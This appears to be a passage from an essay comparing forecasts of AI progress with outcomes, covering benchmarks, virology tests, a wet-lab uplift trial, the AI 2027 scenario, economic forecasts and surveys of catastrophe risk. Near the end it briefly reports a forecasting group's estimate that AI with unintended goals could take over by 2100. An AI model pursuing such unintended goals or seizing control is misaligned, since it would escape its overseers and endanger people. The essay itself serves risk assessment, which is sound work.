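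The experts' error on FrontierMath is harder to attribute to luck. In one of LEAP's 2025 waves, 23% of experts predicted that AI would saturate the benchmark's first three difficulty levels by the end of 2030. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version of the fourth and hardest level. A system that scores this high on the hardest problems will very probably pass 90% on the easier ones. That would prove the other 77% of experts wrong roughly four years before the deadline.

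LEAP's panelists will probably prove too cautious about METR's time horizon as well. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public for the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model that METR added during the survey, had already reached 3.1 hours in May.

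The experts' median would be right only if the record rose by just 10% or so in the rest of the year. If it doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of December. Even if it doubled every seven months, it would reach nearly 7 hours. The official result could still be lower if METR doesn't test a better model by then.

FRI also asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. A four-month doubling time for task length would put the date around October 2026. When experts and superforecasters disagreed in the December 2025 wave, the experts had usually expected more progress, but on this question the superforecasters expected faster progress.

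### Virology tests and laboratory work

The largest underestimate of AI's test scores was in biology, and so was one of the clearest cases of forecasters expecting too much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. It asked them when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments with viruses.

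FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then gave the test to teams of virologists. They found that OpenAI's o3 model could match a top-performing team in April 2025, months after the survey. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent had expected this after 2030. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that individual virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of them on matched questions.

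The forecast dates were more than five years too late, but the respondents probably misjudged AI's existing abilities as much as its future progress. AI passed the threshold so soon after the survey that the best models must have been close to it when people answered. A biologist who didn't follow new AI models could easily have missed this. Organisers could separate the two kinds of error by asking respondents to estimate AI's current score before they forecast its next one.

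Forecasters made the opposite mistake about what beginners could do with AI in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized controlled trial that Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 76 of them internet access without AI, and the other 77 internet access plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

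Before the results were known, FRI asked 77 people to predict how many participants in each arm would complete all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

| Forecasters | Number | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
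|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between 8% and 30% | Between 16% and 40% |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Superforecasters were the most accurate of the three groups and virologists the least. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never done it. The differences between the groups are uncertain because the samples were small, and none was statistically significant. But when Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time.

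The trial is stronger evidence that forecasters overestimated how often beginners would succeed than that they overestimated how much AI would help. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI succeeded, so the true success rate with AI was very probably below about 13%, and even the superforecasters' 16% was too high. But the median forecasts across all forecasters, 27% with AI and 12% without, imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and Hong and colleagues could not rule that out. So few people succeeded in either arm that their 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62.

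To get a more precise estimate, the researchers pooled results from all the tasks in a statistical model, which gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). They ran this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The virologists' medians imply almost the same ratio (40/30, or 1.33), even though they were the least accurate of the three groups at forecasting the success rates.

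AI did seem to help people make partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with AI also finished about six days earlier, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

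Models that could outperform most virologists on a written test therefore gave beginners little measurable advantage in completing the work. Participants had to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and carry out delicate procedures by hand. After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of participants with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Repeating the trial with newer models would test whether these revised forecasts are too low.

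### *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025

AI 2027, the safety community's best-known scenario, contained enough numerical predictions for its creators, the AI Futures Project, to grade it early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, progress predicted to take six months would take about nine.

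The estimate depends on how the group combined the results. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. But seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the group averaged within categories first, which gives between 58% and 66%. This lowered the group's own grade, but it is sensible because computing power matters less to the scenario than what AI companies can do with it.

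*AI 2027* overestimated progress most clearly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted. The group also concluded that AI was speeding up research at AI companies less than predicted, mainly because the group had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025.

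Faults in the test explain at most part of the error in the SWE-bench forecast. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the test, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. A score of 85% may have been impossible for a model that hadn't seen the answers, but the models of mid-2025 still scored about ten points below this ceiling.

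METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 66% of the pace shown in the group's original graph, but that graph contained an error. Compared with the trajectory the group's model should have produced, the horizon advanced at 104% of the predicted pace. Readers saw the erroneous graph, so 66% is the fairer grade for the published forecast, though 104% is better evidence about the underlying model.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, so their grades for the qualitative ones, most of which they judged to be on pace, call for the most caution. They were right, for instance, that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants and that these agents would struggle to win many users. They acknowledged overestimating the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which they had put at three to nine months and later estimated at zero to two months. One reader complained that the scenario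 predicted "frequently" updated models without saying how often. The group published a spreadsheet of its quantitative predictions that outsiders can check.

The 65% is a grade for a scenario that was faster than its authors' median forecasts, so it doesn't directly measure the accuracy of those medians. It also covers only about the first nine months. In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI advances from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, those periods become 32 and 49 months, so the advance would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years, and adjusting for this gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

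Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast similarly fast progress in *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He predicted that secret algorithms would give the US a lasting lead. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades that prediction as wrong because the best Chinese models were only three to six months behind. It leaves open his prediction that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

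### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 in which people could forecast the same events. It attracted 421 respondents, who could skip any question (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

AI Digest recruited most of the forecasters through its newsletter and the social network X, and they resembled the safety community more than they resembled typical experts. Epoch AI reports that half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that the result would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Most were early in their careers. Of the 73% who had some professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less.

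The respondents forecast the best score at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks related to AI research:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
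| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much closer to the actual results than those in the XPT, and some were too high while others were too low. But respondents were forecasting only a year ahead, while the XPT's participants were forecasting about three. The largest error was on Cybench, where some respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might attract scrutiny.

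The FrontierMath median was so accurate partly by coincidence. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. Combining the two sets of forecasts produced the overall median of 40%.

Respondents who gave ranges were reasonably well calibrated. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of their 80% ranges contained the result, close to the 80% expected with perfect calibration. The share varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Fewer than half of the respondents to each question gave a valid range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

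Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are very few.

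The weapons question shows that a result can depend heavily on who judges it. Epoch AI concluded that respondents had underestimated AI's ability to help non-experts, because OpenAI had raised its rating of its own models for such help. In Active Site's laboratory trial, however, beginners using AI models from mid-2025 succeeded far less often than forecasters had expected. Both results can be correct, but only the trial measured what beginners achieved with AI.

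Several well-known members of the safety community did well. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had registered her predictions on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3, so she lacked information that most of her competitors had. Peter Wildeford, a regular top performer in forecasting contests, came 14th.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports how three of the project's staff ranked among 413 forecasters. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo came 8th among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement. All three were in the top tenth, which is good evidence that they can forecast a year ahead. But the list includes only staff who agreed to share their names, and their colleague Eli Lifland decided how the questions resolved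 and how to score them. He kept his own rank anonymous for that reason.

Their worst errors came from expecting too much progress. Relative to other respondents, Vollmer's weakest forecast was on SWE-bench Verified, and Kokotajlo's and Larsen's were on RE-Bench. They did particularly well on Cybench, where scores rose faster than most people expected. Some people foresaw the RE-Bench result without expecting fast AI progress in general. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a small pilot study in which many of the specialists and superforecasters already expected AI to saturate that benchmark by 2027.

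Epoch AI found little difference between the forecasting scores of respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The early group averaged −0.014 and the late group 0.059, on a scale where higher was better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time. People who expected human-level AI sooner tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but this neither helped nor hurt them much overall, because progress was faster than the median forecast on some benchmarks and slower on others.

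This is weak evidence about the wider disagreement between the safety community and typical experts. Nine in ten respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, so few people in the late group could have held views close to those of LEAP's median expert. The comparison also depends on only five outcomes, regardless of how many people forecast them.

The AI Futures Project suggested that, on a naive reading, AI is roughly on track for the respondents' median date of 2030 because their benchmark forecasts were about right. But people who expected later dates were equally accurate, which undermines that reading because they could claim the same support for their dates.

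AI Digest and the AI Futures Project have since run a second survey, with questions on benchmark scores, company revenue, the speed-up of AI research and public opinion in 2026. The survey closed on 25 January 2026, but its questions run to the end of that year, so there is no final ranking yet.

### The main records side by side

The sample sizes below count forecasters, except for *AI 2027*, where one team wrote a single scenario.

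| Group | Questions | Error | Sample size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | Three benchmarks and Olympiad gold | Too low: gave the outcomes an average chance of 9.7% | 169 in both XPT groups together | Forecasting Research Institute |
| XPT domain experts | Three benchmarks and Olympiad gold | Too low: gave the outcomes an average chance of 24.6% | 169 in both XPT groups together | Forecasting Research Institute |
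| LEAP experts | Hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | Too low: 14% forecast, at least 33% reached | Panel of 339; not all answered | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts | METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Probably too low: 3.4 hours forecast, 3.1 already reached in May | Panel of 339; not all answered | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Biology experts and generalist forecasters | When AI matches top virologists on a written test | More than five years too late | 68 | Forecasting Research Institute |
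| Superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists | Beginners' success in the laboratory with AI | Too high: 27% forecast, 5.2% succeeded | 77 | Parry and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | *AI 2027*'s numerical predictions for 2025 | Too fast: progress at about 65% of the predicted pace | One scenario, 15 predictions | AI Futures Project |
| AI Digest respondents, mostly with early timelines | Five benchmarks, end of 2025 | Mixed: 20 points too low on Cybench, 7 too high on SWE-bench Verified | 421; 345 to 380 per benchmark | Epoch AI |

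## Forecasts of adoption and economic effects

Someone can correctly forecast how well AI will score on tests and still be wrong about how much people will use it. Firms adopt a capable system only if it is cheap enough and makes few enough mistakes. Regulators may delay its use, and firms may have to reorganise their work before they gain much from it.

Even an AI system that is usually right can save little time. Suppose a task takes a worker 60 minutes by hand. Instructing the system and checking its answer takes 25 minutes, and the worker must do the task by hand whenever the answer is wrong. If the system fails 30% of the time, the task takes 43 minutes on average (25 + 0.3 × 60). If it fails 60% of the time, the average is 61 minutes, and the worker is better off without AI. Adoption could therefore stay low for years while test scores improve, then rise quickly once systems are reliable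 enough to save time.

Even where AI can help, many workers don't use it. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) linked US workers' use of generative AI to detailed job tasks. In 80% of occupations and for 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of workers used it, but in most of these occupations and tasks fewer than half did. Measures of how much AI could help with a job explained only about half the variation in use between workers.

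### LEAP's forecasts for 2030

Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's panelists about several kinds of adoption in the US.

| Measure | Recent value | Median expert's forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 5.2% (January–February 2026) | 18% |
| Ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles | About 4% in California (September 2025) | 20% |
| Electricity used for AI | About 1% (2024 estimate) | 7% |

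The work-hours figure comes from economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, who found that 43% of workers used AI on the job, according to TechInformed. If those people worked typical hours, they used AI for about 12% of their time (5.2/43). Even if every worker used AI that much, the share of work hours would reach only 12%, so the experts' forecast also requires heavier use by each worker.

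The trend in robotaxi use is unclear. FutureSearch reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, doubled its weekly paid rides from 250,000 in April 2025 to 500,000 in late March 2026. In mid-November the company was still saying "over half a million". Weekly rides could have grown somewhat since March, but Waymo's co-chief executive had expected a million a week in 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), Waymo can sometimes start paid rides within months of mapping a city, but progress is much slower elsewhere, especially where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis.

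The 4% figure for California comes from comparing Waymo's million rides in September 2025 with the 25 to 27 million monthly Uber and Lyft trips that the blogger Donnelly calculates from the state regulator's figures. Waymo's national share was almost certainly lower, since it served only ten cities even after the expansion Digital Today describes. Sherwood News reports that JPMorgan analysts expect Waymo to have 7% of the US market by 2030, though they say this could be conservative. If they are right, other companies' robotaxis would need another 13% of the market for LEAP's forecast to come true.

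### The wrong baseline for work hours

LEAP's panelists saw an estimate that AI already assisted 2% of work hours. It came from an early version of a paper by Bick and co-authors, who later revised their estimate to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%, and describe the panelists' 18% forecast as roughly four times the current level, although the panelists thought they were predicting a ninefold rise from 2%.

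Nobody can tell what the panelists would have answered if they had seen the revised figure. A panelist who expected use to grow ninefold would have said 37%, one who expected it to grow by 16 percentage points would have said 20%, and one who estimated the 2030 level directly would still have said 18%. If use reaches 30% in 2030, the panel will have underestimated the level but overestimated the proportional growth.

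A later survey of economists, described below, gave a baseline of 3.35%, and the median economist forecast only 10.1% for 2030. The higher baseline didn't lead to a higher forecast, although the two surveys had different respondents and differed in other ways. FRI could measure the baseline's effect on forecasts by showing the revised figure to a random half of its panel.

The measurement is also imprecise. With the same proportional uncertainty, a midpoint of 18% would have a range of about 7% to 29%. The organisers need to decide in advance whether the midpoint will count as the result, or both groups will be able to claim success.

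### From hours of use to hours saved

Generative AI can be widely used and still have a small effect on productivity. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, found that 54.6% of US adults under 65 used it, up ten points in a year. In February 2025, the same economists had estimated in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* that it raised the productivity of the whole workforce by 1.1%, based on users' reports that it had saved them 5.4% of their working time. A safety researcher who cites the adoption figure and an economist who cites the productivity estimate may therefore not disagree.

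Self-reports of time saved may also be wrong, as METR found in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They brought 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. METR also collected forecasts of how AI would affect the time taken.

| Source of estimate | Change in time taken when programmers could use AI |
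|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

Economists and machine learning experts made almost the same mistake, so neither kind of expertise helped. Even after AI had slowed them down, the programmers believed it had saved them time. This is a reason to doubt other self-reports, including the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's employees estimated in a company survey. But the trial covered only a few people working on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase in time was 2% to 39%.

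METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested a speedup instead. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. The uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 mentioned earlier comes from these results (1/0.96 and 1/0.82). Neither reduction is statistically distinguishable from zero, and METR thought both estimates were too low. The original forecasters may have been right about the direction but too early, though even the larger estimate is only about half the effect the experts had predicted.

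### Economists' forecasts of growth and employment

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), is the most detailed comparison of economists' forecasts with those of other groups. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 in the AI industry and 25 in AI policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public.

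The survey took eight hours on average, and only 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. The economists who took part were younger and less cited than those invited, and only two came from the researchers' list of well-known economists. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to the main results.

Participants forecast economic growth and labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one). They then forecast both again under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, which were similar to LEAP's. The table shows each group's medians.

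| Group | Annual growth, 2025–2029 | If AI progress is rapid | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | If AI progress is rapid | Participation, 2050 | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

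Growth averaged 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, and participation was 62.6% in January 2025. Economists expected growth close to that average even though they gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance. Their forecast was still higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts the researchers compared it with.

Part of the expected fall in participation is due to an ageing population. To estimate AI's part, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts for 2050 under slow progress (59.2%) and rapid progress (55.0%). The difference of 4.2 percentage points equals about 11 million people, which the researchers rounded to 10 million. They caution that the two scenarios may differ in other ways, so the gap is not a clean estimate of AI's effect.

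The economists expected little change in unemployment, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. They forecast a rate of 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI progress is rapid. Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could raise the rate to between 10% and 20% within five years. This is one of the clearest disagreements between a company head and the economists, and official statistics will show by about 2030 who was closer.

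The economists were less certain than their medians suggest. Assuming rapid progress, they gave an 80% range of 1% to 7% for annual growth in the late 2040s. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives their equivalent range for labour force participation in 2050 as 45.5% to 61%. At the lower end, tens of millions of people would have left the labour force.

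The economists most often cited the slow spread of earlier technologies to explain their modest growth forecasts, since electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned shortages of power and chips, trade wars and lower immigration. Participants with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs before 2030 that would outweigh these obstacles.

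The scenarios counted an ability as achieved only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people, so cost and reliability should explain little of the economists' caution about the rapid scenario. Most of that caution must come from regulation, reorganisation, physical shortages and limits on how much extra cognitive work can add to an economy.

### Disagreement about speed or about effects

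Economists and AI specialists in the NBER study gave almost the same probability of moderate or rapid AI progress, at 61% and 62% respectively. They differed more over the long-run effects of the same progress. The AI specialists forecast annual growth of 5.3%, which would double the economy in about 13 years, while the economists forecast 3.5%, which would take about 20 years.

Economists also disagreed with each other more about effects than about speed. Karger and colleagues divided the variance in their growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts:

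| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI capabilities accounts for only 0.3% of the variance. A summary quoted on Tyler Cowen's blog put the figure at 5.2% (Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026)), but almost all of that share is individual economists' own uncertainty.

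That figure is so small partly because the economists expected similar growth in every scenario. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Two economists who accepted these numbers could differ by at most 1.3 percentage points, even if one was certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress.

The result would be very different if rapid progress meant 15% growth. Suppose two people expect 15% growth with rapid progress and 2.5% without it. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 40%, their average forecasts are 3.75% and 7.5%. Many people who hold the transformative-AI view expect effects on that scale, so their growth forecasts depend heavily on how fast they think AI will progress. The NBER result describes disagreement among economists and can't be applied to the gap between economists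 and the safety community.

The study may also count some disagreement about capabilities as disagreement about economics. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but some forecasts run to 2050, so one participant could assume that rapid progress continues after 2030 and another that it stops. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have imagined different abilities for the same scenario, although the written explanations suggested that this was a minor problem. They also suspect that participants relied too heavily on the historical data shown beside the questions.

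Others think forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Tom Cunningham that reached this conclusion. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise attributes the wide range of published growth estimates largely to AI researchers expecting AGI when most economists don't. This explanation fits the most extreme published estimates better than it fits the NBER sample, which contained few people with extreme views about capabilities.

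A model from Anthropic's research institute suggests that adoption may account for much of the gap. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) describe three illustrative scenarios for 2030. In the most extreme, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the NBER study's rapid scenario, AI *could* do most cognitive work, but participants have to judge how much it actually does.

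Researchers comparing the safety community with typical experts could separate these disagreements by asking both groups for three forecasts: what AI will be able to do, how much work it will do given those abilities, and how fast the economy will grow given that amount of work. If the two groups agreed on the last forecast, their dispute would be about capabilities and adoption rather than economics.

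### Claims about revenue, jobs and coding

The safety community has made fewer numerical forecasts about the economy than about AI capabilities. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, most of whom expected human-level AI early, forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The actual total was about $30 billion, nearly twice the median forecast. They forecast most benchmark scores fairly accurately, so they underestimated what customers would pay for AI more than they underestimated the technology.

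Revenue shows that customers find AI worth buying, but it is weak evidence of AI's effect on the whole economy. The companies' $30 billion came from customers around the world and equaled about 0.1% of US GDP. Tenfold growth would still be consistent with the gradual view.

*AI 2027* made bolder claims about 2026. In the scenario, AI assistants make the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster early in the year. Late in the year, AI begins to take jobs, the market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and the US stock market has risen by 30%. The stock market claim is easy to check, but it is a weak test of the scenario because share prices can rise for many reasons. Checking the speed-up requires access to a company's internal data.

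The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people with up to a year of experience made up 7% of new hires at the 15 top technology companies, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert on its LEAP panel expected the share to stay near 7% through 2040. Another sharp fall would support *AI 2027*, while a recovery to 15% would count against both that forecast and the panel's. Neither result would show that AI was responsible, since some panelists attributed the decline to general economic conditions.

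### Observations that would separate the two views

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for the gradual view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In November 2025 they published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who are on the other side of the dispute. The statement identifies some evidence that won't settle the dispute. Narayanan is also a co-author of the report on LEAP.

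Both sides agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon and that AI would matter at least as much as the internet. They expected AI to behave like a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", but agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed in the near future. They accepted that AI might continue to fail at mundane tasks and that strong AGI might not arrive this decade.

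High benchmark scores and large revenues therefore can't decide between them. The following observations would be more informative, although neither side has agreed to these thresholds:

- **Unsupervised work.** The transformative-AI view predicts that AI will soon complete weeks of ordinary office work without a person checking each step. If firms still needed people to check most of it in 2029, that would favour the gradual view. The share of work hours that AI *assists* is a poor test, because it counts a worker who asks a chatbot for advice.
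- **The pace of AI research.** If AI takes over research at the leading companies, the AI Futures Project expects progress to accelerate sharply. If AI wrote nearly all the code but progress didn't accelerate, experiments, computing power or human judgement would probably be the bottleneck.
- **Very small, very valuable companies.** LEAP's median expert gave a 5% chance that at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. Three such companies by 2028 would suggest that AI was replacing whole organisations, though a stock market bubble could have the same effect.
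- **Growth after a breakthrough.** Economists' 90th percentile for average annual growth in 2025–2029, assuming rapid progress, was 5.5%. Growth above 10% within a few years of strong AGI would be strong evidence against the gradual view. Growth near 3% for a decade afterwards would be strong evidence for it.

Both sides could also be partly right. In *AI 2027*, the decisive events happen inside one company, before most firms have reorganised around AI. Normal growth and employment in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence against the scenario. An early test would require measuring the pace of research inside AI companies.

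## Forecasts of catastrophe and why the groups stay apart

Nobody can yet score a forecast of catastrophe by 2100, so researchers have tried to find out why the two sides' forecasts differ so much and what evidence would bring them closer.

### Superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT

In the XPT, a catastrophe meant that AI killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar, who summarised the results with FRI, gives these medians:

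| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction by that date is eight times as high. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median is 200 times as high, because the superforecasters' median is only one in a million.

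The superforecasters still took AI seriously. They thought it was about half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (2.13% versus 4%), but about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% versus 0.074%). When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Neither group persuaded the other much, even though forecasters worked in teams for months and FRI offered prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

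FRI also rewarded people for predicting both groups' answers about the years after 2030. The fifth of AI experts who did this best gave a median chance of only 0.24% for extinction by 2100, and the best fifth of superforecasters gave 0.088%. This is at most weak evidence that more careful forecasters worry less, because the top fifth of experts was five people, and superforecasters scored higher than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small social group who often discuss forecasts with each other, so their high scores may reflect familiarity more than insight.

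Some forecasters with strong records on near-term events are far more worried. In 2022 Samotsvety, a group known for its success in forecasting competitions, estimated a 25% chance that AI with goals its developers didn't intend would take over by 2100 if no other catastrophe came first. A takeover could leave most people alive, so this figure isn't comparable with the XPT's 0.38% for extinction.

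### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

Some readers of the XPT's results suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other. Scott Alexander argued that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and had too little time to absorb them among a dozen other questions. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results.

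The organisers recruited 11 sceptics from the XPT, nine of them superforecasters. All 11 had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasoning well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. To find these participants, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

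Each participant had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also received a reading list on AI risk and could question three outside experts who worked on AI risk. The project was therefore a better test of whether the case for concern would persuade sceptics than of the reverse.

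Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which here meant extinction or a permanent collapse.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

After two months, the least worried member of the concerned group still forecast a higher risk of catastrophe than the most worried sceptic. Six concerned participants had lowered their forecasts and none had raised theirs. But three of those six cited policy responses to AI as their reason. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to react.

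Part of the gap comes from doubts about whether AI could kill the last survivors. When asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the groups gave medians of 32% and 1%, which differ by a factor of 32 instead of about 170. Doubts about the last survivors therefore account for a factor of about five, and the remaining factor of 32 is a disagreement about whether mass death will happen at all.

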